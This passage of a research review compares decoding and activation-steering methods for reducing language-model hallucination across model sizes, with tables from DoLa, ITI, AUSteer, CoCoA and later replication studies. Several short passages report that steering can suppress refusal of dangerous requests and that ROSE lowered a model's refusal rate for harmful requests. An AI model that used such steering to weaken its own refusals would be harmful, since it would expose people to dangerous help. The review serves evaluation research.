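| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 34.4 → 47.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 39.4 → 52.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 38.4 → 52.0 |

The true-and-informative score rose by 13.9, 12.2, 17.4 and 14.4 points, so the gains showed no sign of shrinking. However, the largest model had nine times as many parameters as the smallest but a baseline score only 8 points higher, so this tests the effect of size more than that of baseline strength.

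The truth score alone did vary, from 30.4 to 62.5 percent before DoLa was applied, and the gain shrank as the baseline rose: 11.7 points, then 10.0, then 4.1, then a loss of 6.1 for LLaMA-33B. That model declined 38 percent of the questions without DoLa and 8 percent with it, and it got some of the newly answered questions right and others wrong. The right answers raised its true-and-informative score, and the wrong ones didn't lower it, because "no comment" already counted as a failure. DoLa therefore made LLaMA-33B hallucinate more, raising its false answers from 37.5 to 43.6 per hundred questions, even though its true-and-informative score rose more than that of any other LLaMA size.

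Among the questions each model answered, DoLa's gain is between 13 and 14 points at all four sizes. DoLa may therefore have improved the answers about equally at every size, and the differences in the other columns may come from how often each model declined to answer. This isn't certain, because the plain model and the DoLa version answered different sets of questions.

The same experiments also tested contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur, and it pushed the larger models in the opposite direction. LLaMA-33B answered "no comment" 62.7 percent of the time, and its true-and-informative score rose by only 5 points. Chuang and colleagues suspect the reason is that the prompt suggests this reply and the 33B model follows instructions better than the 7B model. Subtracting the weaker model's predictions would then exaggerate the difference, so a better base model can change the kind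 of effect a method has as well as its size.

The gain changed differently with model size on other tests in the paper. FACTOR presents a long passage with four possible continuations, one of them correct. On its Wikipedia part, the baseline rose with size from 58.6 to 72.2 percent, while the gain fell from 3.6 points at 7B and 13B to 0.8 at 33B and 0.2 at 65B. DoLa removed 9 percent of the errors at 7B and less than 1 percent at 65B, so the gain shrank much more than it would have if DoLa had removed a fixed share of errors. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, the gain grew with the baseline. DoLa lowered the score by 0.3 points at a baseline of 10.8 percent and raised it by 2.8 points at a baseline of 51.2 percent.

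On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the MC1 gain was 6.6 points at 7B and close to zero at the larger sizes. MC2 gains were 13 to 23 points, though half of the gain at 7B came from leaving out a normalisation step in the scoring.

Very weak models didn't benefit from DoLa. On GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, it lowered accuracy on the news part of FACTOR from 41.0 to 22.2 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that such a small model stores too little knowledge for its layers to differ usefully. Models with similar baselines also gained different amounts. MPT-7B, a model from another developer, started at 26.6 percent on the true-and-informative score, almost the same as LLaMA-7B, but gained 19.4 points compared with LLaMA-7B's 13.9.

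### Three models of the same size

The first inference-time intervention (ITI) experiments used models that all had 7 billion parameters but differed in training. Li and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA-7B and two instruction-tuned models derived from it. They used half of TruthfulQA to find the directions and the other half to test them, then swapped the halves. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the method changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

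| Model | True-and-informative score | Gain in points | Relative error reduction | Shift in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 11.8 | 17% | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.6 | 48% | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 22.5 | 46% | 1.41 |

The weakest baseline gained least from ITI, in both percentage points and relative error reduction. Readers of the abstract could conclude the opposite, because it quotes only Alpaca's result. Alpaca did gain more points than the stronger Vicuna, 32.6 against 22.5, but ITI removed nearly the same share of each model's errors. It removed 48 percent of Alpaca's errors, and removing the same share of Vicuna's would have produced a gain of 23.4 points.

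The truth score rose by about the same amount in both models, 33.9 points for Alpaca and 33.0 for Vicuna, which ended at 88.6 percent. Vicuna's joint score rose slightly less than Alpaca's, mostly because its answers became less informative.

Why the pretrained-only model gained so little is unclear. Instruction tuning could leave a model with more unexpressed knowledge for steering to bring out. But the last column suggests a simpler explanation, that the intervention was weaker on LLaMA. ITI shifted Alpaca's predictions more than twice as far as LLaMA's, and Vicuna's five times as far.

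Li and colleagues also applied the directions and settings found on TruthfulQA to other tests of LLaMA-7B. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the model had to rate a true answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Its accuracy rose from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on TriviaQA and from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions. TriviaQA showed the smaller gain in points, but errors fell by 14 percent there, compared with 9 percent on Natural Questions. The model and the intervention were the same in both cases, and only the difficulty of the test differed.

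### Steering strength and model size

Two studies compare steering on small and large models of one family and seem to disagree. Both use contrastive activation addition, which starts from pairs of texts $(x_+, x_-)$ that end in a wanted and an unwanted answer. It averages the difference between the internal states $A_l$ that the two produce at layer $l$, and adds this average to the state for a new input $x$:

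$$A'_l(x) = A_l(x) + \frac{\alpha}{|D|}\sum_{(x_+,\,x_-)\in D}\big(A_l(x_+) - A_l(x_-)\big).$$

$D$ is the set of pairs and $\alpha$ the steering strength.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The behaviour was refusing dangerous requests, such as one for help with stealing money, and had nothing to do with factual truth. They tried every layer and took the largest effect for each model. It declined with size, and they fitted the curve

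$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ the number of parameters. With $x$ in billions, the curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline lies between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable constants, fitted to three models, is no evidence for an exponential law. Ali and colleagues guess that the additional computation in a larger model drowns out the added vector.

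They also found that, at every size, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it. They suggest this is because safety training had already pushed these chat models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room to increase it.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), including Ali, tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They measured a range of behaviours, including honesty, power-seeking and several personality traits, by asking the model to choose between two written answers. The important difference is that they varied the steering strength, from −10 to +10. On the 8B model, positive steering increased the wanted behaviour only up to a strength of about 2, after which the effect reversed. On the 70B model, the useful range extended to about 6. The peak effect, averaged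 over behaviours, was the same for both models.

They describe the 70B curve as a horizontally stretched copy of the 8B one. If the stretch is threefold, a strength of 1 has the same effect on the 70B model as a strength of one third has on the 8B model. An experimenter who tested both at 1 would conclude that steering weakens with size, although the larger model only needed a higher strength. Testing both at 4 would suggest the opposite, that steering improves with scale, because that strength still helps the 70B model but makes the 8B model worse.

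This could explain the decline on Llama 2, because Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the average length of the differences it came from and left larger strengths to later work. But this is a guess, since the two studies differ in model generation and behaviour, and neither includes a test of higher strengths on Llama 2.

Stronger steering may also do more harm. Hao and colleagues report that the 70B model stayed coherent at strengths that made the 8B model ramble. Yet the larger model seems to have lost more on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. At a strength of 2, with vectors made from 89 examples, its score fell by about 8 percent, while the 8B model's score rose slightly. When the researchers replaced the original test with realistic user questions, steering made no clear difference at either size. The two models' equal peak on familiar test questions is therefore weak evidence that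 steering would help a large model in practice.

### Close to the ceiling

None of these experiments has a baseline near 100 percent on truthfulness, but *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one on another kind of test. Its method, AUSteer, identifies single numbers in a model's internal state that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, with right answers than with wrong ones. It then scales at most 100 of them up or down.

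One of their tests is COPA. In each of its 500 test questions, the model picks which of two alternatives is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. COPA tests common sense, not truthfulness, so it is included here to show how gains change on real data when few errors remain. For models with two versions of AUSteer, the table gives the better result.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Gain in points | Relative error reduction |
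|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 70.8 → 82.8 | 146 → 86 | 12.0 | 41% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.4 → 97.6 | 113 → 12 | 20.2 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8 → 86.0 | 81 → 70 | 2.2 | 14% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 86.0 → 90.2 | 70 → 49 | 4.2 | 30% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 89.0 → 91.2 | 55 → 44 | 2.2 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 → 95.4 | 55 → 23 | 6.4 | 58% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93.4 → 97.8 | 33 → 11 | 4.4 | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.6 → 99.2 | 7 → 4 | 0.6 | 43% |

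The top and bottom rows show that how the two models' gains compare depends heavily on the measure. AUSteer improved Llama-2-7B-Chat by 12.0 points and Llama-3.3-70B by only 0.6, but it removed about the same share of each model's errors.

For the 70B model, though, the whole gain is three more correct answers. Even if AUSteer fixed three answers and spoiled none, three changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all go the same way a quarter of the time. On two larger tests, AUSteer removed a smaller share of the same model's errors, 11 percent on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 8 percent on WinoGrande (another test of common sense).

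The relative error reduction between those two rows ranges from 14 to 89 percent, with no visible trend. Llama-2-13B-Chat and Qwen3-8B started at the same accuracy, but Qwen3-8B gained nearly three times as much, so the baseline score explains only part of how well AUSteer works on a model.

### Newer methods on newer models

Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, return to TruthfulQA with models released since 2024. Their method, CoCoA, rests on the idea that a model's internal state changes more from layer to layer when it is about to state something false. Wherever several next tokens are plausible, the method writes out a short continuation $S$ from each and picks the one with the highest

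$$\log p_S\,(1 + \alpha\, d_S),$$

where $p_S$ is the continuation's probability, $d_S$ the disagreement between the middle layers while the model processes it, and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty. Since $\log p_S$ is negative, disagreement lowers the score, and most of all for unlikely continuations.

They tried two measures of disagreement, and the table uses the better one for each model. They also ran DoLa on the same models.

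| Model | Joint score, plain | Joint score, CoCoA | Joint score, DoLa | False answers per hundred, plain → CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 50.2 | 44.1 | 34.0 → 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.9 | 53.4 | 48.7 | 27.3 → 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 44.8 | 32.1 | 42.5 → 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.7 | 40.2 | 27.5 | 31.0 → 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.2 | 51.9 | 34.3 | 27.3 → 25.0 |

The model with the lowest baseline score gained the most, 12.4 points. Within the Qwen family, CoCoA gained 2.2 points at 7B and lost 2.5 at 14B, although both models started at almost the same score. CoCoA made the 14B model decline to answer more often, 37 percent of the time instead of 22.5, which lowered the joint score. False answers also fell, so the result is a partial success if the goal is to reduce hallucinations. DoLa showed the opposite pattern on LLaMA-33B.

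The joint score in this table is calculated differently from the one in the DoLa paper. Subbalakshmi and colleagues multiply the overall percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, whereas Chuang and colleagues count the answers that are both. Multiplication gives a model credit for being truthful on some questions and informative on others. With that formula, DoLa's original gains on the four LLaMA models would be 12.1, 10.0, 9.0 and 9.0 points instead of 13.9, 12.2, 17.4 and 14.4, while the relative error reduction would stay at 16 or 17 percent. The multiplied score therefore shows close to textbook shrinkage for the same answers that show none under the DoLa paper's score.

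DoLa did badly on the Qwen models, losing 10, 15 and 18 points as size increased. It had made the LLaMA models decline to answer less often, but it made the Qwen models decline much more often, up to 54.5 percent of the time at 14B. The losses may partly reflect a poor choice of layers. Subbalakshmi and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, always contrasted the last layer with the upper half of the network, whereas Chuang and colleagues chose the range of layers for each model and task.

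With $\alpha = 0$, CoCoA's formula ignores disagreement between layers and picks the most probable continuation, but Llama-3.1-8B's score still rose from 37.8 to 42.2. About a third of CoCoA's 12.4-point gain therefore came from comparing whole continuations instead of single tokens.

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, try to improve how ITI chooses which attention heads to steer. ITI ranks heads with linear probes. REAL instead trains a small network to compress each head's output into a sequence of discrete codes, and ranks the head by how well those codes separate truthful answers from untruthful ones. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two procedures chose largely different sets of 48 heads.

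Across eight Llama and Qwen models, REAL scored on average 20 percent higher than ITI on truthfulness, and 81.5 percent higher in the best case. These percentages are relative to ITI's score, not the unmodified model's, so on their own they can't show whether the gain shrinks on stronger models. A 20 percent improvement is 8 points if ITI scored 40, and 15 points if it scored 75. A very large improvement might also mean that ITI had failed on that model. Zhan and colleagues give examples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which ITI made the answers worse. Asked to name the villainous Gremlin, the unmodified model declined to answer, while the version with ITI invented a character called Harry Futterman.

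### Limits of a sweep by the inventors

Comparing models of different sizes changes many things at once. LLaMA-65B has more layers than LLaMA-7B, stores more facts, and declines to answer more often. Qwen and Llama models also differ in their training data. No experiment here varies the baseline score while holding other factors fixed, and gains sometimes differ even when baselines are equal, which suggests that those factors matter a good deal.

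The number of models is also small. DoLa's four gains, for example, range from 12 to 17 points, and each TruthfulQA score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a mild trend with model size in either direction could go undetected. The standard error is larger for REAL, at about 2.4 points, because its test set has 409 questions.

Inventors also put more effort into tuning their own method than into the base model. Feng and colleagues searched both of AUSteer's settings over a range from 1 to 100 for each task. They gave rival steering methods a similar search, but the plain model had nothing to tune except its prompt, which stayed fixed. A quick search with 100 examples worked almost as well for Llama-2-7B-Chat, though. Its average accuracy over five tasks was 61.0 percent with the quick search, 61.3 with the full search and 56.0 without steering. The fixed prompt may be the more serious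 problem. In the ITI experiments, adding worked examples to LLaMA-7B's prompt raised its score from 30.5 to 49.5, a larger gain than ITI produced with the same share of labelled questions.

The inventors choose which models appear in their tables, so the tables may leave out a method's failures. Subbalakshmi and colleagues left a rival method, DeCoRe, out of the comparison on Qwen2.5-32B because its output had degenerated. They disclose this, but anyone who averaged DeCoRe's results over the remaining four models would overestimate how well it works on larger ones.

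## Independent tests on newer models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten open models from seven families, with about 7 to 72 billion parameters. Only one of these, Llama 1 7B, appears in the original DoLa experiments. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) compared 15 methods, including DoLa and ITI, mostly on instruction-tuned models. In both independent studies, most of the gains disappear, and higher baselines explain only part of this.

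### DoLa on ten models

Da Silva and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR. For each model they tried four ranges of layers and then six strengths of the plausibility filter, and reported the setting that scored best on the test questions. This should make DoLa look slightly better than it is. The table gives percentages without and with DoLa, ordered by baseline MC2.

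| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
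| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Baseline strength alone doesn't explain which models gained on TruthfulQA. Only Pythia and Llama 1 clearly gained, and both have low baselines, which is consistent with the shrinkage expected from arithmetic. But OLMo 7B started between them on MC2 and gained nothing on any of the three measures. Llama 2 7B started 2 points above Llama 1 and gained 1 point instead of 11. Instruction tuning doesn't explain the difference either, since all ten models appear to be pretrained-only.

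The drop in MC2 from 63 to 46 percent on Qwen 2 72B overstates how much DoLa lowers MC2, because it was measured at the filter strength with the best MC1 score, which had a poor MC2 score. At the strength used in the original DoLa paper, MC2 fell only 3 points, to 60 percent, though no setting reached the baseline.

Llama 1's gain also depends on the setting, because it came from switching off the plausibility filter. With the filter at its original strength, Llama 1 scored 25.5 percent on MC1 with DoLa and 25.7 percent without it, and DoLa raised its MC2 score by only 3.6 points.

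The paper's main results and its appendix differ for three models. For Qwen 2 7B, MC2 falls from 58 to 51 percent in the main results but rises from 49 to 51 in the appendix. The appendix baseline matches one of the DoLa results for that model to four decimal places on all three TruthfulQA scores, so it is probably a copying error. For Llama 3 70B, MC2 does not change in the main results but falls by about 2 points in the appendix. No model except Pythia and Llama 1 gains more than 2 points on TruthfulQA in either version.

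### A scoring shortcut that favours long answers

Chuang and colleagues originally reported an MC2 score of 64 percent for Llama 1 7B with DoLa, rather than 52, because they left out a normalisation step. DoLa's contrast is a difference between logarithms, and it needs a function called softmax to turn it back into probabilities that sum to one. Da Silva and colleagues found that without this step the scores are all positive, so each extra token raises an answer's total. This favours longer answers, and for some TruthfulQA questions the longest answer is the right one.

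To test this explanation, they removed the contrast between layers. They shifted the plain model's token scores so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and skipped the softmax. The table shows MC2 percentages for five models.

| Model | Plain | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Plain plus a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |
| Llama 1 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
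| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |

Without the softmax, DoLa appears to help all five models, bringing each to 61 to 63 percent. The gain shrinks from 22 to 15 points as the baseline rises only because these final scores are so similar. Adding a constant, which carries no information about truth, does about as well on four of the models.

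The shortcut may still affect newer comparisons. *LayerCake* (2025), which introduces another method for contrasting layers, lists DoLa scores of 34.2, 64.6 and 32.9 percent on MC1, MC2 and MC3 for LLaMA3-8B. These are closer to the scores Da Silva and colleagues got for the same model without the softmax (33.2, 63.4 and 32.1 percent) than with it (31.7, 48.8 and 23.9 percent).

### Why the contrast between layers may carry no signal

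DoLa relies on the right answer gaining probability gradually through the layers, while the wrong one is already likely early on. For two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$, its preference for $a$ is

$$\log\frac{q_N(a)}{q_N(b)} - \log\frac{q_M(a)}{q_M(b)},$$

where $q_N$ is the last layer's prediction and $q_M$ the earlier layer's. The first term is the plain model's own preference. If the earlier layer gives both tokens about the same probability, the second term is close to zero, and DoLa ranks them just as the plain model does.

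Da Silva and colleagues checked this by converting the internal state after each layer into token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. This would explain why DoLa made almost no difference to OLMo and Mistral, but not why the Qwen models got worse.

They also looked for the cause of this late rise. Many recent models have a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text, so they tested whether that was responsible by comparing intermediate versions of OLMo, published by its developers, from before and after that stage. They found no significant difference, and the late rise was already there after 100 billion tokens of training. They also found no link with architectural features such as the number of layers or attention heads.

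Another possible explanation is the amount of training text. The two models that gained from DoLa had the least, with 300 billion tokens for Pythia and a trillion for Llama 1. The other models with published figures were trained on at least two trillion. However, OLMo showed the late rise after fewer tokens than Pythia's total, which counts against this explanation.

These results cover only multiple-choice scores. OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 judges that scored free-text answers, so the researchers did not re-test DoLa's gains of 12 to 17 points on the true-and-informative score. In the CoCoA experiments, DoLa helped Llama-3.1-8B but not the Qwen models, so its free-text gains may partly hold on some newer models.

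Da Silva and colleagues also tested two steering methods meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, on tasks such as naming capitals and translating words. One of them, function vectors, adds the average output of selected attention heads to the model's internal state. With default settings, it reached 90 percent of the accuracy of a prompt with five worked examples in only 20 percent of model-task combinations. After the researchers tuned its strength and the number of heads, it did so in 52 percent. These tasks don't measure hallucination, but the results show that re-testing a method with default settings can make it look much weaker than it is.

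### How far TruthfulQA baselines have risen

In the 2023 experiments, baseline true-and-informative scores ranged from 26.9 percent for LLaMA-7B to 51.5 percent for Vicuna. Sun measured 61.1 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 76.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gives a range of 55 to 83 percent for current instruction-tuned models.

It is uncertain how much of this rise is real, because the judges have changed too. Sun had the same 100 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored in three ways, with results of 59, 70 and 83 percent. Even the lowest is about twice LLaMA-7B's score. Multiple-choice scores have risen less. MC2 went from 41 percent for Llama 1 7B to 49 percent for Llama 3 8B, both pretrained-only.

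These baselines still leave room for improvement. ITI removed 48 percent of Alpaca's errors, and the same reduction would take Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 61 to 80 percent. DoLa's 18 percent error reduction on LLaMA-13B would add about 7 points to the same baseline. If the gains are much smaller than this, limited room for improvement can't be the only reason.

### Fifteen methods on instruction-tuned models

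Sun's 15 methods fall into four groups. The first and simplest group changes only how randomly the model picks its words, for example by sampling at a low temperature of 0.3, which keeps the model close to its most probable choices. The second group is DoLa, ITI and contrastive decoding. The third is learned adapters, which are small trained additions to the model, such as TRACE-LD, which adjusts the token scores. In the fourth, the model either reasons before it answers or revises a draft.

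The main comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 100 questions from TruthfulQA. Sun trained the adapters on 512 examples from HaluEval to keep test questions out of the training data.

| Method | True | Informative | Both | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 | – |
| Temperature 0.3 | – | – | 61 | +2 |
| DoLa, best of 7 settings | 65 | 67 | 58 | −1 |
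| Contrastive decoding | 93 | 61 | 57 | −2 |
| ITI, best of 3 strengths | 68 | 65 | 56 | −3 |
| TRACE-LD adapter | 68 | 72 | 60 | +1 |
| HiddenSteer adapter | 58 | 60 | 53 | −6 |
| LoRA adapter | 59 | 57 | 49 | −10 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 | +12 |

None of the established methods or adapters beat changing the temperature, and only self-critique made a large difference. But with 100 questions, the margin of error for each change is roughly 7 to 9 points. The results rule out a gain for ITI close to the 19 points predicted from its error reduction on Alpaca, but they don't rule out the 7-point gain for DoLa predicted from LLaMA-13B.

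Contrastive decoding made the model more cautious. As Sun raised the strength of the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0, true answers rose from 84 to 93 percent, but informative ones fell from 76 to 42 percent and the joint score fell from 66 to 40. At the weakest contrast, the joint score was 7 points above the plain model's score in the paper's table, which lists contrastive decoding only at a strength of 0.5. Unless the two experiments used different questions or judges, a weak contrast helped, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that no such method beat changing the temperature.

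DoLa and ITI may also have done badly because of how Sun implemented them. The official DoLa code doesn't run on Llama 3, so he rewrote both methods, and he tried only three strengths for ITI. The study includes the pretrained-only Llama-3-8B, but the tables give no results for it. Applying the rewritten methods to that model as well would have shown more directly whether instruction tuning removes the gain.

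### Fixes and harms on the full test

Sun ran all 817 questions for three methods and counted the fixes and harms. The plain model scored 61.1 percent, or about 499 right answers and 318 wrong ones. Together, these counts give the fix rate, harm rate and break-even error rate.

| Method | Score | Fixed | Harmed | Fix rate | Harm rate | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 62.1 | 61 | 53 | 19% | 11% | 36% |
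| TRACE-LD | 59.1 | 72 | 88 | 23% | 18% | 44% |
| Self-critique | 64.1 | 68 | 43 | 21% | 9% | 29% |

TRACE-LD corrected more wrong answers than self-critique did, but it also spoiled twice as many right ones. At these rates, it improves accuracy only if the model's error rate is above 44 percent. This model's error rate was 39 percent, so its accuracy fell. On a model with a baseline accuracy of 30 percent, the same rates would produce a gain of about 11 points, close to what DoLa and ITI achieved on LLaMA in 2023. A method that spoils many right answers could therefore raise accuracy on the models of 2023 and lower it on an instruction-tuned model, even if it corrects the same share of errors on both.

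This projection shouldn't be taken too literally. The same calculation predicts a gain of about 10 points from setting the temperature to 0.3, and there is no reason to expect that much from slightly random sampling. Many of the apparent fixes and harms are probably borderline answers that any small change can make right or wrong. Compared with a temperature of 0.3, self-critique produced only 7 more fixes and 10 fewer harms.

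Further measurements may explain why TRACE-LD does so much harm. Its gate should limit it to risky tokens, but the gate was almost always fully open, averaging 0.997 out of 1. The adapter changed 15 percent of the tokens, spread evenly over the answers, and just over half of those were function words such as "the" and "of". Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because Sun trained 43 versions with different settings and their scores all fell within 4 points of one another.

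Of the three methods, only self-critique had a statistically significant effect, a gain of 3.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 5.6, $p = 0.021$). If none of the three worked, the chance of at least one reaching this level of significance would still be about 6 percent, so the evidence is only moderate.

### Training data, judges, length and noise

Sun's main finding is that the gain from the TRACE-LD adapter turns into a loss under stricter evaluation. The adapter gained 7.5 points when it was trained partly on TruthfulQA questions. When it was trained on HaluEval, it gained 1 point on 100 questions and lost 2 points on the full test. This finding does not cover DoLa or ITI.

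The paper's results are inconsistent about how much the training data matters. In a separate experiment, an adapter trained on 220 TruthfulQA examples, a 27 percent overlap with the test set, lost 1.5 points, while one trained on HaluEval gained 1.5. The main text gives a gain of 7.5 points with almost the same overlap. Testing on training questions can inflate a score, but these numbers don't establish by how much.

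The evidence is clearer that the choice of judge and prompt affects the results. On the same answers, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the adapter gained 1 point under one prompt and lost 3 under another that included a scoring rubric. With Qwen-235B as the judge, it lost 21 points. Sun says that the wording of the prompt shifts scores by 7 points, but the plain model scored 59 under one Llama prompt and 83 under the other. Both shifts are larger than most of the effects under study.

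Answer length and refusals mattered less. The adapter's gain of 1 point fell to 0.5 when Sun compared answers of similar length, and became a loss of 2.2 when he left out refusals. Changing the evaluation's random seed moved scores by about 1.3 points, so these differences are close to the noise.

Sun gives 4.8 points as the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, but applies this figure to the full test in one place and to 200 questions in another. Given the counts of fixes and harms, 4.8 points seems about right for the full test, but the threshold for 200 questions is probably 7 to 9 points. Many of the paper's comparisons use 100 or 200 questions.

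### Chain-of-thought and self-critique

Chain-of-thought prompting did better than the methods that change individual tokens. The table shows results for two models on three tests, ordered by baseline score. Gains are in percentage points, and the relative error reduction is for chain-of-thought.

| Model and test | Baseline score | Chain-of-thought gain | Relative error reduction | Self-critique gain | TRACE-LD gain |
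|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HaluEval | 36.6 | +19.4 | 31% | +0.4 | −5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HaluEval | 39.0 | +29.5 | 48% | +30.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 61.1 | +12.0 | 31% | +3.1 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 62.8 | +16.0 | 43% | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.6 | +5.6 | 23% | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 76.1 | −0.6 | −3% | +5.9 | +3.9 |

The gain from chain-of-thought generally shrinks as the baseline rises. Sun reports the same trend over a wider range, with a gain of 16 points at a baseline of 63 percent and 2 points at 90 percent. The relative error reduction also falls, from 43 to 20 percent. The method may still be just as effective at fixing errors, because it would produce both gains if it corrected 48 percent of wrong answers and made 3 percent of right answers wrong at each baseline. Two data points aren't enough to confirm this,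 and the baselines in the table reflect the difficulty of the test as well as the strength of the model.

Self-critique shows no such trend. Its largest gain was 30.5 points, for Qwen on HaluEval. Chain-of-thought gave Qwen almost the same gain on that test, which suggests that the plain prompt may have worked poorly for Qwen there.

To find out what makes these prompts work, Sun compared several versions on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Chain-of-thought raised Llama-3-8B's score from 61 to 73 percent, and both self-critique and a simple request to rewrite the draft raised it to 73.5. Answering first and explaining afterwards lowered it to 59.5. A short form of chain-of-thought scored 75 percent with answers less than half as long as the plain model's, so longer answers weren't the reason for the gains.

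These results are hard to reconcile with the full test, where self-critique gained 3.1 points instead of 12.5. Both figures equal a net gain of 25 right answers, the first on all 817 questions (68 fixes minus 43 harms) and the second on only 200. If the 200 questions were part of the same run, self-critique produced no net gain on the other 617. That split is unlikely to be chance, so the prompts or the judging probably differed. The 12-point gain from chain-of-thought comes from the same small set and might also be much smaller on the full test.

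### Effects of model size

Sun reports that self-critique helps larger models more on TruthfulQA. Scores rose by 6 points on a 1B Llama model, 3 on the 8B, 6 on the 7B Qwen and 13 on Llama-3.3-70B. If the 70B model made no more errors than the 8B one, self-critique must have fixed at least a third of its errors, compared with 21 percent for the 8B model. A larger model may be better at recognising its own mistakes. But the trend depends on using the 8B result from the full test. In the 200-question result, the 8B model gained 12.5 points, almost as much as the 70B model.

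Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several other methods in a third study, *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. Their four instruction-tuned models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, so none is close to the frontier models of 2026. The methods include DoLa and ROSE, a form of contrastive decoding that subtracts the predictions the model makes when prompted to behave badly. They also tested intention analysis, a prompt against misuse that makes the model work out what the user wants before it answers. The table shows MC1 percentages on TruthfulQA.

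| Model | Plain | DoLa, upper layers | ROSE | Intention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.5 | 31.3 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7 | 31.0 | 44.8 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.1 | 38.2 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.7 | 48.7 | 56.1 | 47.6 |

DoLa again made little difference or made results slightly worse. Si and colleagues suggest that this is because they gave the models no worked examples, whereas the original experiments did. But Da Silva and colleagues put six examples in each prompt and also found no gain on Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral, so the lack of examples is probably not the main reason.

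ROSE shows that gains can persist on larger models. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the baseline rose by 10 points and the gain fell from 14.1 to 12.0 points, but ROSE cut errors by 20 percent on both. On Llama 2 7B, which had almost the same baseline as the 8B model, it gained only 3.3 points. ROSE also lowered the 70B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8 to 48.8 percent, and its refusal rate for harmful requests from 88 to 70 percent.

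Multiple-choice scores can miss even more serious damage. Spectral editing, one of the steering methods in the study, left the 70B model's MC1 score almost unchanged at 40.9 percent, but the model's rating on a test of open-ended conversation fell from 8.95 to 1.0, the lowest possible. Si and colleagues found that settings for this method didn't carry over from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

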